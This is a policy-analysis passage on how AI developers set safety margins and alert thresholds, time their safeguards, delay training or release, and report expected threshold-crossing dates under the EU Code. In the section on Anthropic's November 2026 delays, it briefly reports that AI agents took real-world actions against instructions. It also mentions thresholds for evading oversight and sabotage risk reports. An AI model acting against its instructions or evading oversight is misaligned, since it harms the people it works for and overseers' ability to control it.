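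The testing interval uses up part of the margin, because a model may reach the alert level the day after a test. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A model that narrowly missed the alert level could grow 4-fold before the next test, leaving only 1.5-fold of a 6-fold margin. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every 6-fold increase and to set the alert level at least 6-fold below the threshold. In the worst case, a model that narrowly missed the alert level in one test would reach the threshold by the next.

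The developer also has to decide in advance how it will respond to an alert. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could continue training if it had already prepared the next level's security measures and switched them on. Otherwise it had to pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the threshold, training could not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic chose the 6-fold margin so that training could continue safely during the tests, not to give engineers time to build safeguards after an alert.

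### How many months a margin lasts

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a margin of m lasts

12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives a hypothetical example of a normal year in which computation increases 3-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, for 9-fold growth in total. Twice that rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. In October 2024, Anthropic roughly estimated that growth had averaged 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, including an informal guess for improvements made after training.

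| Growth per year | A 6-fold margin lasts | Left after three months without a test | Left after six months without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | About a day |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | Nothing |

The last two columns show the worst case, in which a model reaches the alert level just after a test. Running the tests and interpreting the results takes more time, ideally about a month according to the 2024 policy. With 81-fold growth and tests every three months, that leaves less than a month to prepare.

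Anthropic's first full set of safeguards against biological misuse took at least nine and a half months, longer than any figure in the last two columns. A planner can also run the calculation backwards and ask how wide the margin would have to be for each measure. With three months between tests, and ignoring the time needed to analyse them, the answers are:

| Measure | Lead time | Margin at 9-fold growth | At 35-fold | At 81-fold |
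|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an existing filter | 10 days | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| First full set of misuse safeguards | 9.5 months | 10-fold | 41-fold | 97-fold |
| Anthropic's broad security upgrade | 16 months | 32-fold | 280-fold | 1,050-fold |
| Security against the most capable states (SL5) | 3 years | 1,260-fold | 104,000-fold | 1.6 million-fold |

A 6-fold margin is wide enough only for adjusting a filter that already exists. A developer could widen it to 10-fold without much trouble, but a 1,000-fold margin would mean setting the alert at the level of a model from years earlier. To treat such a weak model as a sign of danger, the evaluators would have to extend a trend over several generations of models, which is the kind of long-range forecast the test was supposed to replace.

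### Why Anthropic dropped the 6-fold margin

Anthropic kept the 6-fold margin for just over a year. In its October 2024 review, it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It could not confidently predict margins with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, and had found that a three-month deadline led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

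The new policy replaced the margin with a burden of proof on Anthropic. The company would fully assess any model that was 4-fold ahead of the last one it had assessed, or that had six months of improvements since then. It then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques, and forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next assessment. If it could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on this basis in May 2025, without confirming that a model had done so.

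Requiring proof of safety is more cautious than waiting for a high score, especially when the tests are unreliable, but it is harder to plan around. With a 6-fold margin, an engineer could estimate the months left after an alert. Under the 2024 policy, the safeguards had to be ready whenever the company's arguments stopped being convincing, and there might be no separate warning beforehand.

Anthropic's current policy sets no fixed margin. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. A 6-fold margin would last less than six months at 81-fold growth, so the separate analyses matter most when progress is fast. According to the policy, it may also be sensible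 to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Such thresholds would restore a form of early warning.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind still uses alerts but no longer gives the margin a fixed size. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an alert threshold as a level meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Either test scores or expert judgement can trigger an alert. The company does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions if their gains could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

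The company may test more often, or move the alert to widen the margin, if progress becomes too fast for the current one. If the speed of progress doubles, the margin has to be squared to last the same number of months, so a 6-fold margin becomes 36-fold.

After an alert, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test was too easy, but a company could also raise the threshold to put off expensive work, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was behind the change.

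Google DeepMind has become less definite about what it will do if safeguards are not ready. In 2024 it said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests, to keep models from reaching dangerous capability thresholds without protection. In February 2025 it said only that its response might involve a hold. The 2026 version of its policy requires an internal review to find the remaining risk acceptable before release, and the reviewers may consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker protections.

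The 2026 version also adds lower "tracked" levels, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to evade basic oversight. Because the company must have some safeguards in place at these levels, it may begin part of the work for the critical levels sooner.

The alerts have given outsiders little advance notice. The company's first biological alert became public only when it released the model. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's published documentation also reports that the model reached the cyber alert threshold. A hospital or software maker could learn from this that stronger attacks may be coming, but not how long it has to prepare.

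### How testing institutes measure distance

Testing institutes examine models from several companies and often don't know how much computation went into them, so they need a unit other than computation. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete.

A planner can set the alert by task length, measured as the time a task takes an expert. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could reliably complete 40-hour tasks. If a filter takes a year to build and tests run every three months, the alert would have to come 15 months before models reach that level. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the alert should be set at tasks of about 4.4 hours. Task length is easier to observe than effective compute, but someone still has to decide which length is dangerous. This is harder for biology, because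 a model can match experts on written laboratory questions without helping a novice much in a real laboratory.

### Why warnings come late

Tests can underestimate a model when elicitation is weak. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by letting it reason step by step or try a question several times. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked these two basic techniques, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. Google DeepMind recognises that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. For AI research, however, it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does, so its own rate of progress is useful evidence.

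**Gains after release.** Users can make a released model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer on each problem. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated the gain from all improvements after training at roughly 3-fold a year. At that rate, a model released with a 6-fold margin would have a 2-fold margin a year later without any further training. Anthropic used elapsed time to account for these gains because it had no good way to measure them. A developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts when the margin shrinks, but not to copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

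A single training run can use up a safety margin much faster than the industry's yearly growth rates of 9-fold or 81-fold would suggest. If a three-month run reaches the threshold at the end, the model has a sixth of its final computation after about two weeks. A 6-fold margin then lasts two and a half months, whatever the yearly growth rate. Testing during the run helps, but Anthropic cautioned that a half-trained model may score too low because its fine-tuning is incomplete.

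Any safety margin also depends on capabilities improving without sudden jumps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes there will be no large jumps in general capability as long as computation and research effort increase gradually, but it does not assume any limit on how fast capabilities improve from month to month. A test could therefore trigger an alert well below the threshold, as designed, and still leave too few weeks to act.

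**Saturated tests.** Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer measure how far they are from a dangerous capability. Anthropic's quick biology tests reached this point before the company could say whether its models were dangerous. Once a model succeeds in every run of a simulated cyberattack, a stronger model cannot score higher. Evaluators can still compare how much each success costs, but to measure new abilities they need a harder simulated network, which takes time to build.

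In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. At this stage the safety margin is too small or too uncertain to measure, and careful reviewers could disagree about whether the safeguards are already due.

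Automated AI research can also shorten the warning time for every other threshold. Anthropic now defines its automated research threshold partly by a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If a model crosses it, the safety margins for biology and cybersecurity will last half as long, and evaluators will have to widen them or test more often when their staff are busiest.

### When to rely on a warning test

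A warning test is most useful when forecasts are poor and the remaining work can be done quickly. A team that ran the virology troubleshooting test on the best models every three months would have known by July 2025 that o3 had matched the experts, while a team that relied on Williams and colleagues' survey would not have expected this until after 2030. The test also saves money if the capability never arrives, because the developer doesn't start the work before an alert.

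If work takes longer than the margin lasts, the planner has to schedule it from a dated forecast, however uncertain. Shorter work can wait for an alert, and most projects include both kinds. For example, the SL5 Task Force wants companies to finish construction and vetting in advance, so that they need only six months to switch to the highest level of security. They could start that switch when an alert comes. With tests every three months, the margin would have to last nine months, which requires a margin of about 5-fold if growth is 9-fold a year, or 27-fold if growth is 81-fold a year. A company that waited for an alert before choosing a building site would be years late, unless it stopped training more capable models in the meantime.

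## Gaining time by delaying training or release

When a safeguard won't be ready by the crossing date, the developer can gain time by delaying training, restricting who may use the model, or delaying its sale. But one company's delay does little to slow its competitors, so it helps that company's own security team far more than it helps a hospital or a vaccine maker.

### What each kind of delay moves

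A developer can start training later, limit how its own staff use the finished model, release the model to vetted users first, or withhold it from general release. Only delaying training can postpone the date when a model crosses the capability threshold, because a finished model has already crossed it, even if nobody outside the company knows.

| Delay | Crossing date | Date of wide access | Date of first harm |
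|---|---|---|---|
| Start training later | Later, unless a competitor gets there first | Later only if other developers depend on this one | Later if wide access is later |
| Limit internal use | Unchanged for this model, later for models it would have helped to build | Little change, though theft is less likely | Later if the danger is the model's own behaviour |
| Release to vetted users first | Unchanged | Little change | Possibly later, if defenders use the time well |
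| Withhold general release | Unchanged | Later only if others would have copied from its answers | Later for misuse of this company's product |

Withholding a model can delay wide access to its capabilities by limiting distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If a company doesn't sell a model, competitors have fewer of its answers to train on.

The choice of what to block also changes how developers behave. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period during which a company could keep training a model, but its staff could use it only for safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The proposal does not block training as well, partly because better methods would then pile up unused during the wait, and the next model could be a larger jump in capability.

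### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help, so the company kept it off general sale and offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first users were about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

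Finding flaws was faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that the patch doesn't break anything, and then every user has to install it. Early access to the model shortens only the first part of this work.

The restricted release also served as a warning. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, defenders would have had just as long before other developers caught up, but they would not have known they needed to hurry.

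About five months passed between the announcement and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September. But the attackers mostly used cheaper models against familiar weaknesses, so that gap doesn't measure how long it took them to get abilities like those of Mythos.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays in one essay. The delays concern different models and safeguards, though some news reports treated them as one.

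Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

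Separately, Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

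The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes this as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately.

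The held-back releases are the best evidence so far that a developer will wait for a late safeguard even when its own policy doesn't require it to. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it still postponed the launches. The delay in training is harder to judge from outside. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

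Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Earlier pauses did follow incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training in late summer 2026 after their AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. A pause that follows an incident can only prevent later ones.

Delay may also cost a developer less than executives fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but they did not rush to sell over a six-week delay.

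### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The day after Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's forecasting model probably slightly understates the effect. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. If researchers keep finding better methods and testing them on smaller models, a run that starts in January can make up much of the lost time.

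The 14-day wait is shorter but would have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps applying it to every new model. Each wait delays the model's help in building the next one, and these delays add up over several generations. The group has also estimated the effect of stronger measures, including the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to require.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
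|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
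| 60–90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Limit of 15 percent on computing for capabilities research | Rapid self-accelerating progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates don't confirm one another, because *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Larsen and Dean, who propose the computing limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), belong to that project. Lifland's medians come from wide distributions. The figures for a 60–90-day wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

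The order of the results is more reliable than the number of days. Waiting periods gain limited time because research continues with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. A limit on computing gains more because it slows the research itself. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research would move most of that share to serving customers, safety research and safeguards.

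Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since he is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic gives up and Lifland is measuring when a capability arrives. A company that delays by six weeks could lose half of a three-month lead while pushing back the capability's arrival by only a few days.

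The people protecting the weights do gain all six weeks, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the effect of reassigning staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If they bring the readiness date forward by a month, that matters far more to the plan than pushing the crossing date back by two days.

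Some critics think the approach is too timid and would not be satisfied with a six-week delay, even if all of it counted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei proposes slowing to 85. Lifland welcomes the steps but thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development.

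### Competitors and open-weight models

Suppose the leading developer is three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, and both are about to train a model with a dangerous capability. If the leader waits six weeks, the competitor will train such a model three weeks after the leader would have. At best, a delay by one company postpones the first such model by the length of the delay or by the company's lead, whichever is shorter.

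In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for everyone to slow down together.

For defences outside AI companies, the relevant competitors are those who publish their models' weights. How far their models lag behind the best is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, put the lag at about a year in 2024 and about three months on average in late 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that it is at most a few months. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The NCSC expects open models to match the network attacks of GPT-6.2 Astra sometime in 2027,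 which implies a lag of one to thirteen months.

Six months is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but it isn't a safe assumption for every capability. An average over many tests can hide a long lag in one field and almost none in another. Open-weight developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practice. Being late is usually worse than being early, so a planner who must choose one number should choose something closer to three months.

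Slowing the leading AI companies may also slow their followers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if US companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to distil and steal. This is plausible for followers that copy, but much less so for those that do their own research. It also applies mainly when all US companies slow down, since followers can otherwise copy from whichever one is ahead.

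### The adaptation window

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should use this lag instead of trying to make it permanent. The first developer to reach a capability needs enormous amounts of computing, but later developers need less and less as methods improve, and chips also get cheaper. Toner calls the time this gives society to adapt an adaptation buffer. Defenders can see from the first model what is coming and use the buffer to prepare. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she expects that stopping the spread altogether would require ever more intrusive controls.

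*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for deciding what to do in that period. It traces a harm from the development of a model through its spread and use to the first damage and the wider consequences. Some measures change who has the capability, while adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the later stages. Society can avoid harmful uses, for example by prosecuting people who sell attack tools. It can defend against the harmful uses that still occur, for example by patching hospital servers. It can also remedy the damage, for example by restoring records from backups. As the technology changes, society repeats the cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice.

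The distinction helps with scheduling. A hospital that can't patch every machine before a model is widely available may still be able to test its backups, which takes less time and limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. Project Glasswing was mostly a defensive measure, and it could do little for an organisation with no staff to install the patches.

The main objection to relying on the adaptation window is that it shrinks as costs fall. This is only partly right. Suppose a follower can afford 1/k of the computing used for the first model, and better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of a each year. The window then lasts

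12 × ln(k) / ln(a) months.

If the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing and methods improve 3-fold a year, the window is about 15 months. It stays the same for each new capability, even as older ones come to need less computing, unless the computing gap or the rate of improvement changes. With half the leader's computing, the follower needs under 8 months to catch up. If methods also improve 9-fold a year, it needs under 4. Distillation and theft can shorten the window further, because they let a follower skip much of the research.

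Lifland and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If developers behind the frontier speed up as well, the window could halve, while the time needed to approve a vaccine or replace a hospital's computers stays much the same. Toner's argument still holds for quick measures, but slow ones would have to start from a forecast, as would any work that takes longer than a safety margin allows.

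### A six-week delay and a twelve-month project

Suppose a government needs 12 months to upgrade its hospitals' computer systems. Month 0 is when the leading developer would finish a dangerous model without a delay, and open-weight models follow six months later. The developer decides to finish six weeks (1.4 months) late.

| Case | Hospitals start | Wide access | Hospitals ready | Months exposed |
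|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 |
| Six-week delay, open-weight developers also slip by six weeks | Month 0 | Month 7.4 | Month 12 | 4.6 |
| Six-week delay, open-weight developers keep their schedule | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 |
| The same, but hospitals wait to see the model | Month 1.4 | Month 6 | Month 13.4 | 7.4 |

Even in the best case, the hospitals are exposed for more than four months. If open-weight developers don't depend on the leader, the delay gains the hospitals no time. If officials also wait for proof of the danger before acting, the delay leaves the hospitals exposed for longer, because the proof arrives later while the capability spreads on the same schedule. A developer that delays training should therefore tell defenders what it expects the model to do, so that they can start preparing before the model exists. If it has already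 trained the model, it can give them early access.

Delay alone would close the gap only if the leader, every close competitor and open-weight developers all delayed by six months. The government can get the same result by starting six months before month 0, or nine months before if the lag is three months. It could also protect the most important hospitals first, since finishing a third of the work by month 6 may remove more than a third of the risk.

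If the delay gains only the two or three days that the AI Futures Project estimates, the best case in the table hardly differs from no delay. But that estimate concerns one company's training schedule. A law limiting research at all leading companies could gain enough months to matter for a project of this length.

### Delays that depend on competitors

Since a developer that delays alone gains so little, several developers have made their safety promises depend on what others do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's reviewers may likewise consider similar models with weaker protections. Since February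 2026, Anthropic's policy has provided for a delay if the company both leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

Such clauses are defensible because withholding a model does little to protect the public if its dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, and it deprives legitimate users of a useful product. But the clauses can also lead companies to lower their safeguards to match the least careful competitor. If three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor does without them, a fourth company that ignores safety can free all three from their promises. Anthropic's condition avoids this problem while the company is clearly ahead, but it helps little when two companies are level, which is when each has the most reason to hurry.

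A delay can gain more time if competitors promise to match it. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of the second company and eight months ahead of the third. If the leader alone delays by six months, the dangerous capability arrives at most two months later, but if the second company delays too, it can arrive the full six months later. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from GovAI, sets out how this might work. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work as well. They analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Companies could do this voluntarily, by contract or through a shared auditor, or the law could require it. An agreement between competitors to stop work might break competition law, so the voluntary versions may need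 a government's permission.

Several AI executives say they want to slow down together. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed this in September. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei made the proposal. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the terms.

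Amodei counts on persuasion as well as law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that responsible practices at Anthropic spread because recruits tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that Anthropic has this influence because it stays ahead, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate. Whether any competitor matches the January delay will test Amodei's argument.

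Companies that match each other's delays also need proof that the others have stopped. A company can see when a competitor postpones a launch, but not whether it has postponed a training run. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safeguards and research, and an independent auditor to check the figures. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each model with an auditor to establish the day the waiting period began. Setting up either system would take time, so companies that hope to use a joint delay in 2027 would need to agree on the auditors before any of them has a model to hold back.

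## Rules that require developers to report expected timing

Hospitals, regulators and rival companies could plan better if they knew when a developer expected its models to cross the next capability threshold. Developers are well placed to estimate this because they choose when to train a model and see its test results first. The clearest rule on reporting these estimates is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Developers send the estimates to a regulator, and few have become public.

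### What the EU Code asks for

The chapter applies to companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this currently means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A company that signs must write a safety framework with risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The framework needs tiers for at least four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do.

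Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires the developer to estimate, for each danger with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts that several developers make together. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

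OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has three tiers for biology. Tier 2 matches the High level at which OpenAI has treated its models since ChatGPT agent, so under the Code the company would estimate when it will reach Tier 3. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may have already reached its highest tier. Tier 3 there corresponds to Critical, the level OpenAI could not rule out for a new model in 2026. If that model counts as Tier 3, OpenAI has to define a fourth tier before it can forecast when it will reach it.

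### How the estimate affects decisions

The estimate is one of the chapter's four forward-looking parts. The regulator in the table is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| Duty | How far ahead | When the AI Office learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached (Measure 1.1) | No limit | Within five business days of the company approving its framework |
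| Describe planned development and new safeguards (7.3) | Six months | By a model's release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Review whether the framework is still adequate (1.3) | 12 months | Within five business days of approving any change to the framework |
| Act if a risk will foreseeably soon be unacceptable (4.2) | "Soon" | In the report on the model |

Developers must also use their "best efforts" to collect evidence for the estimate from models already in use (Measure 3.5). For instance, if users are getting much more out of a released model by giving it better tools, the next tier may be closer than the developer thought.

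The six-month outlook is harder to keep vague than the estimate, because it concerns work the company is already planning. It covers the techniques the company will use, how its next models may differ in capability, and which safeguards it will add. If a company estimates that it will reach the next cyber tier in two years but describes a model due in the spring that is far better at hacking, the AI Office would have good reason to ask about the difference. A company normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. However, if it delays the first report until after the release, the interim version doesn't have to include the outlook, so the AI Office may see the outlook only after the public has the model.

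A yearly review alone would not keep the estimate current. At the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. Samwald and colleagues therefore also require developers to keep the framework up to date between reviews, and to review it early if they have reason to think it no longer works.

Measure 4.2 requires a developer that can foresee an unacceptable risk arising "soon" to take appropriate measures before it continues, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release. The Code doesn't define "soon". The most sensible reading would depend on how long the safeguard takes to put in place. Ten days is enough to adjust an existing filter, but a secure data centre takes years.

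To apply that reading, regulators need to know how long safeguards take to build. The Code requires a framework to outline the safeguards for each tier, but not how long they take to build. Suppose a developer reports a 10 percent chance of reaching the next biology tier within eight months. It still has time to build a filter that takes six months, but it should already have started on one that takes twelve. The AI Office can request records of the developer's key decisions, but it would have to know to ask for them. Anthropic's voluntary roadmap includes dates for safeguards, which the Code doesn't require.

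### Signature, enforcement and secrecy

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. In February 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires companies to assess and reduce large-scale risks but doesn't mention crossing dates. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive evidence. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance in some other way, and doesn't have to estimate crossing dates.

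The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance for AI Companies*, enforcement begins a year later for models that were already on the market. The Commission can demand documents, test models, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that leaves out its estimates therefore risks an investigation into whether it complies with the Act. It risks much less if its estimates turn out to be wrong, because under the Code the AI Office treats information about future plans as subject to change.

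Earlier versions of the Code might have led to stricter checks on accuracy. They had key performance indicators, which measure how well a company meets its commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) no longer included these and had tighter reporting duties instead. It had 16 commitments for the most powerful models, while the final version of the chapter on these models has ten and no performance indicators. A developer must therefore report its estimates but has no target for how accurate they should be.

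Companies send the full framework to the AI Office, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office may get little notice from a new developer. The company must approve its first framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and then has five business days to send it, so the first estimate could arrive about a week before the release.

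### State laws in the US

According to Anthropic's summary, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to report when they expect to cross a threshold. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also concern published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also requires independent audits. A developer could comply with all these duties without disclosing when it expects to cross a threshold.

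Anthropic's proposal for a federal law has the same gap. It would require developers to publish a framework and to report on each model when they deploy it. Such a report helps people judge a deployed model, but it comes too late for a hospital that needs a year to prepare.

### Published estimates and METR's template

Neither OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nor xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains an estimate of when the company will reach a higher tier. This doesn't prove that either company has broken the Code. OpenAI calls its document the public summary of its framework, so the AI Office may have dates that the public can't see. xAI uses forecasts of general trends to help analyse risks, but it doesn't publish the definitions of its risk tiers, so a date would mean little to an outside reader.

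Other signatories' public documents contain little more about expected timing. As of July 2026, the French developer Mistral still needed to publish a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for its legal duties. Its announcement lists risk tiers, safeguards, protection of weights and incident response among the contents, but no expected dates. Anthropic's best-known date, early 2027 for automated research, comes from its voluntary roadmap. A planner preparing for biological or cyber threats would need separate estimates.

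A timing estimate could be very short. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy. Its section on timelines has blanks for the number of months until the company exceeds its current highest tier, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It also has spaces for the justification, assumptions and main uncertainties. A model reaches the template's example cyber tier when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

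Suppose a developer reports a 10% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within 8 months, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 48. A government that considers each month of being late nine times as bad as each month of being early should aim to be ready by month 8. If its preparations take a year, it should have started four months ago. If it had looked only at the median, it would have thought it could wait another eight months.

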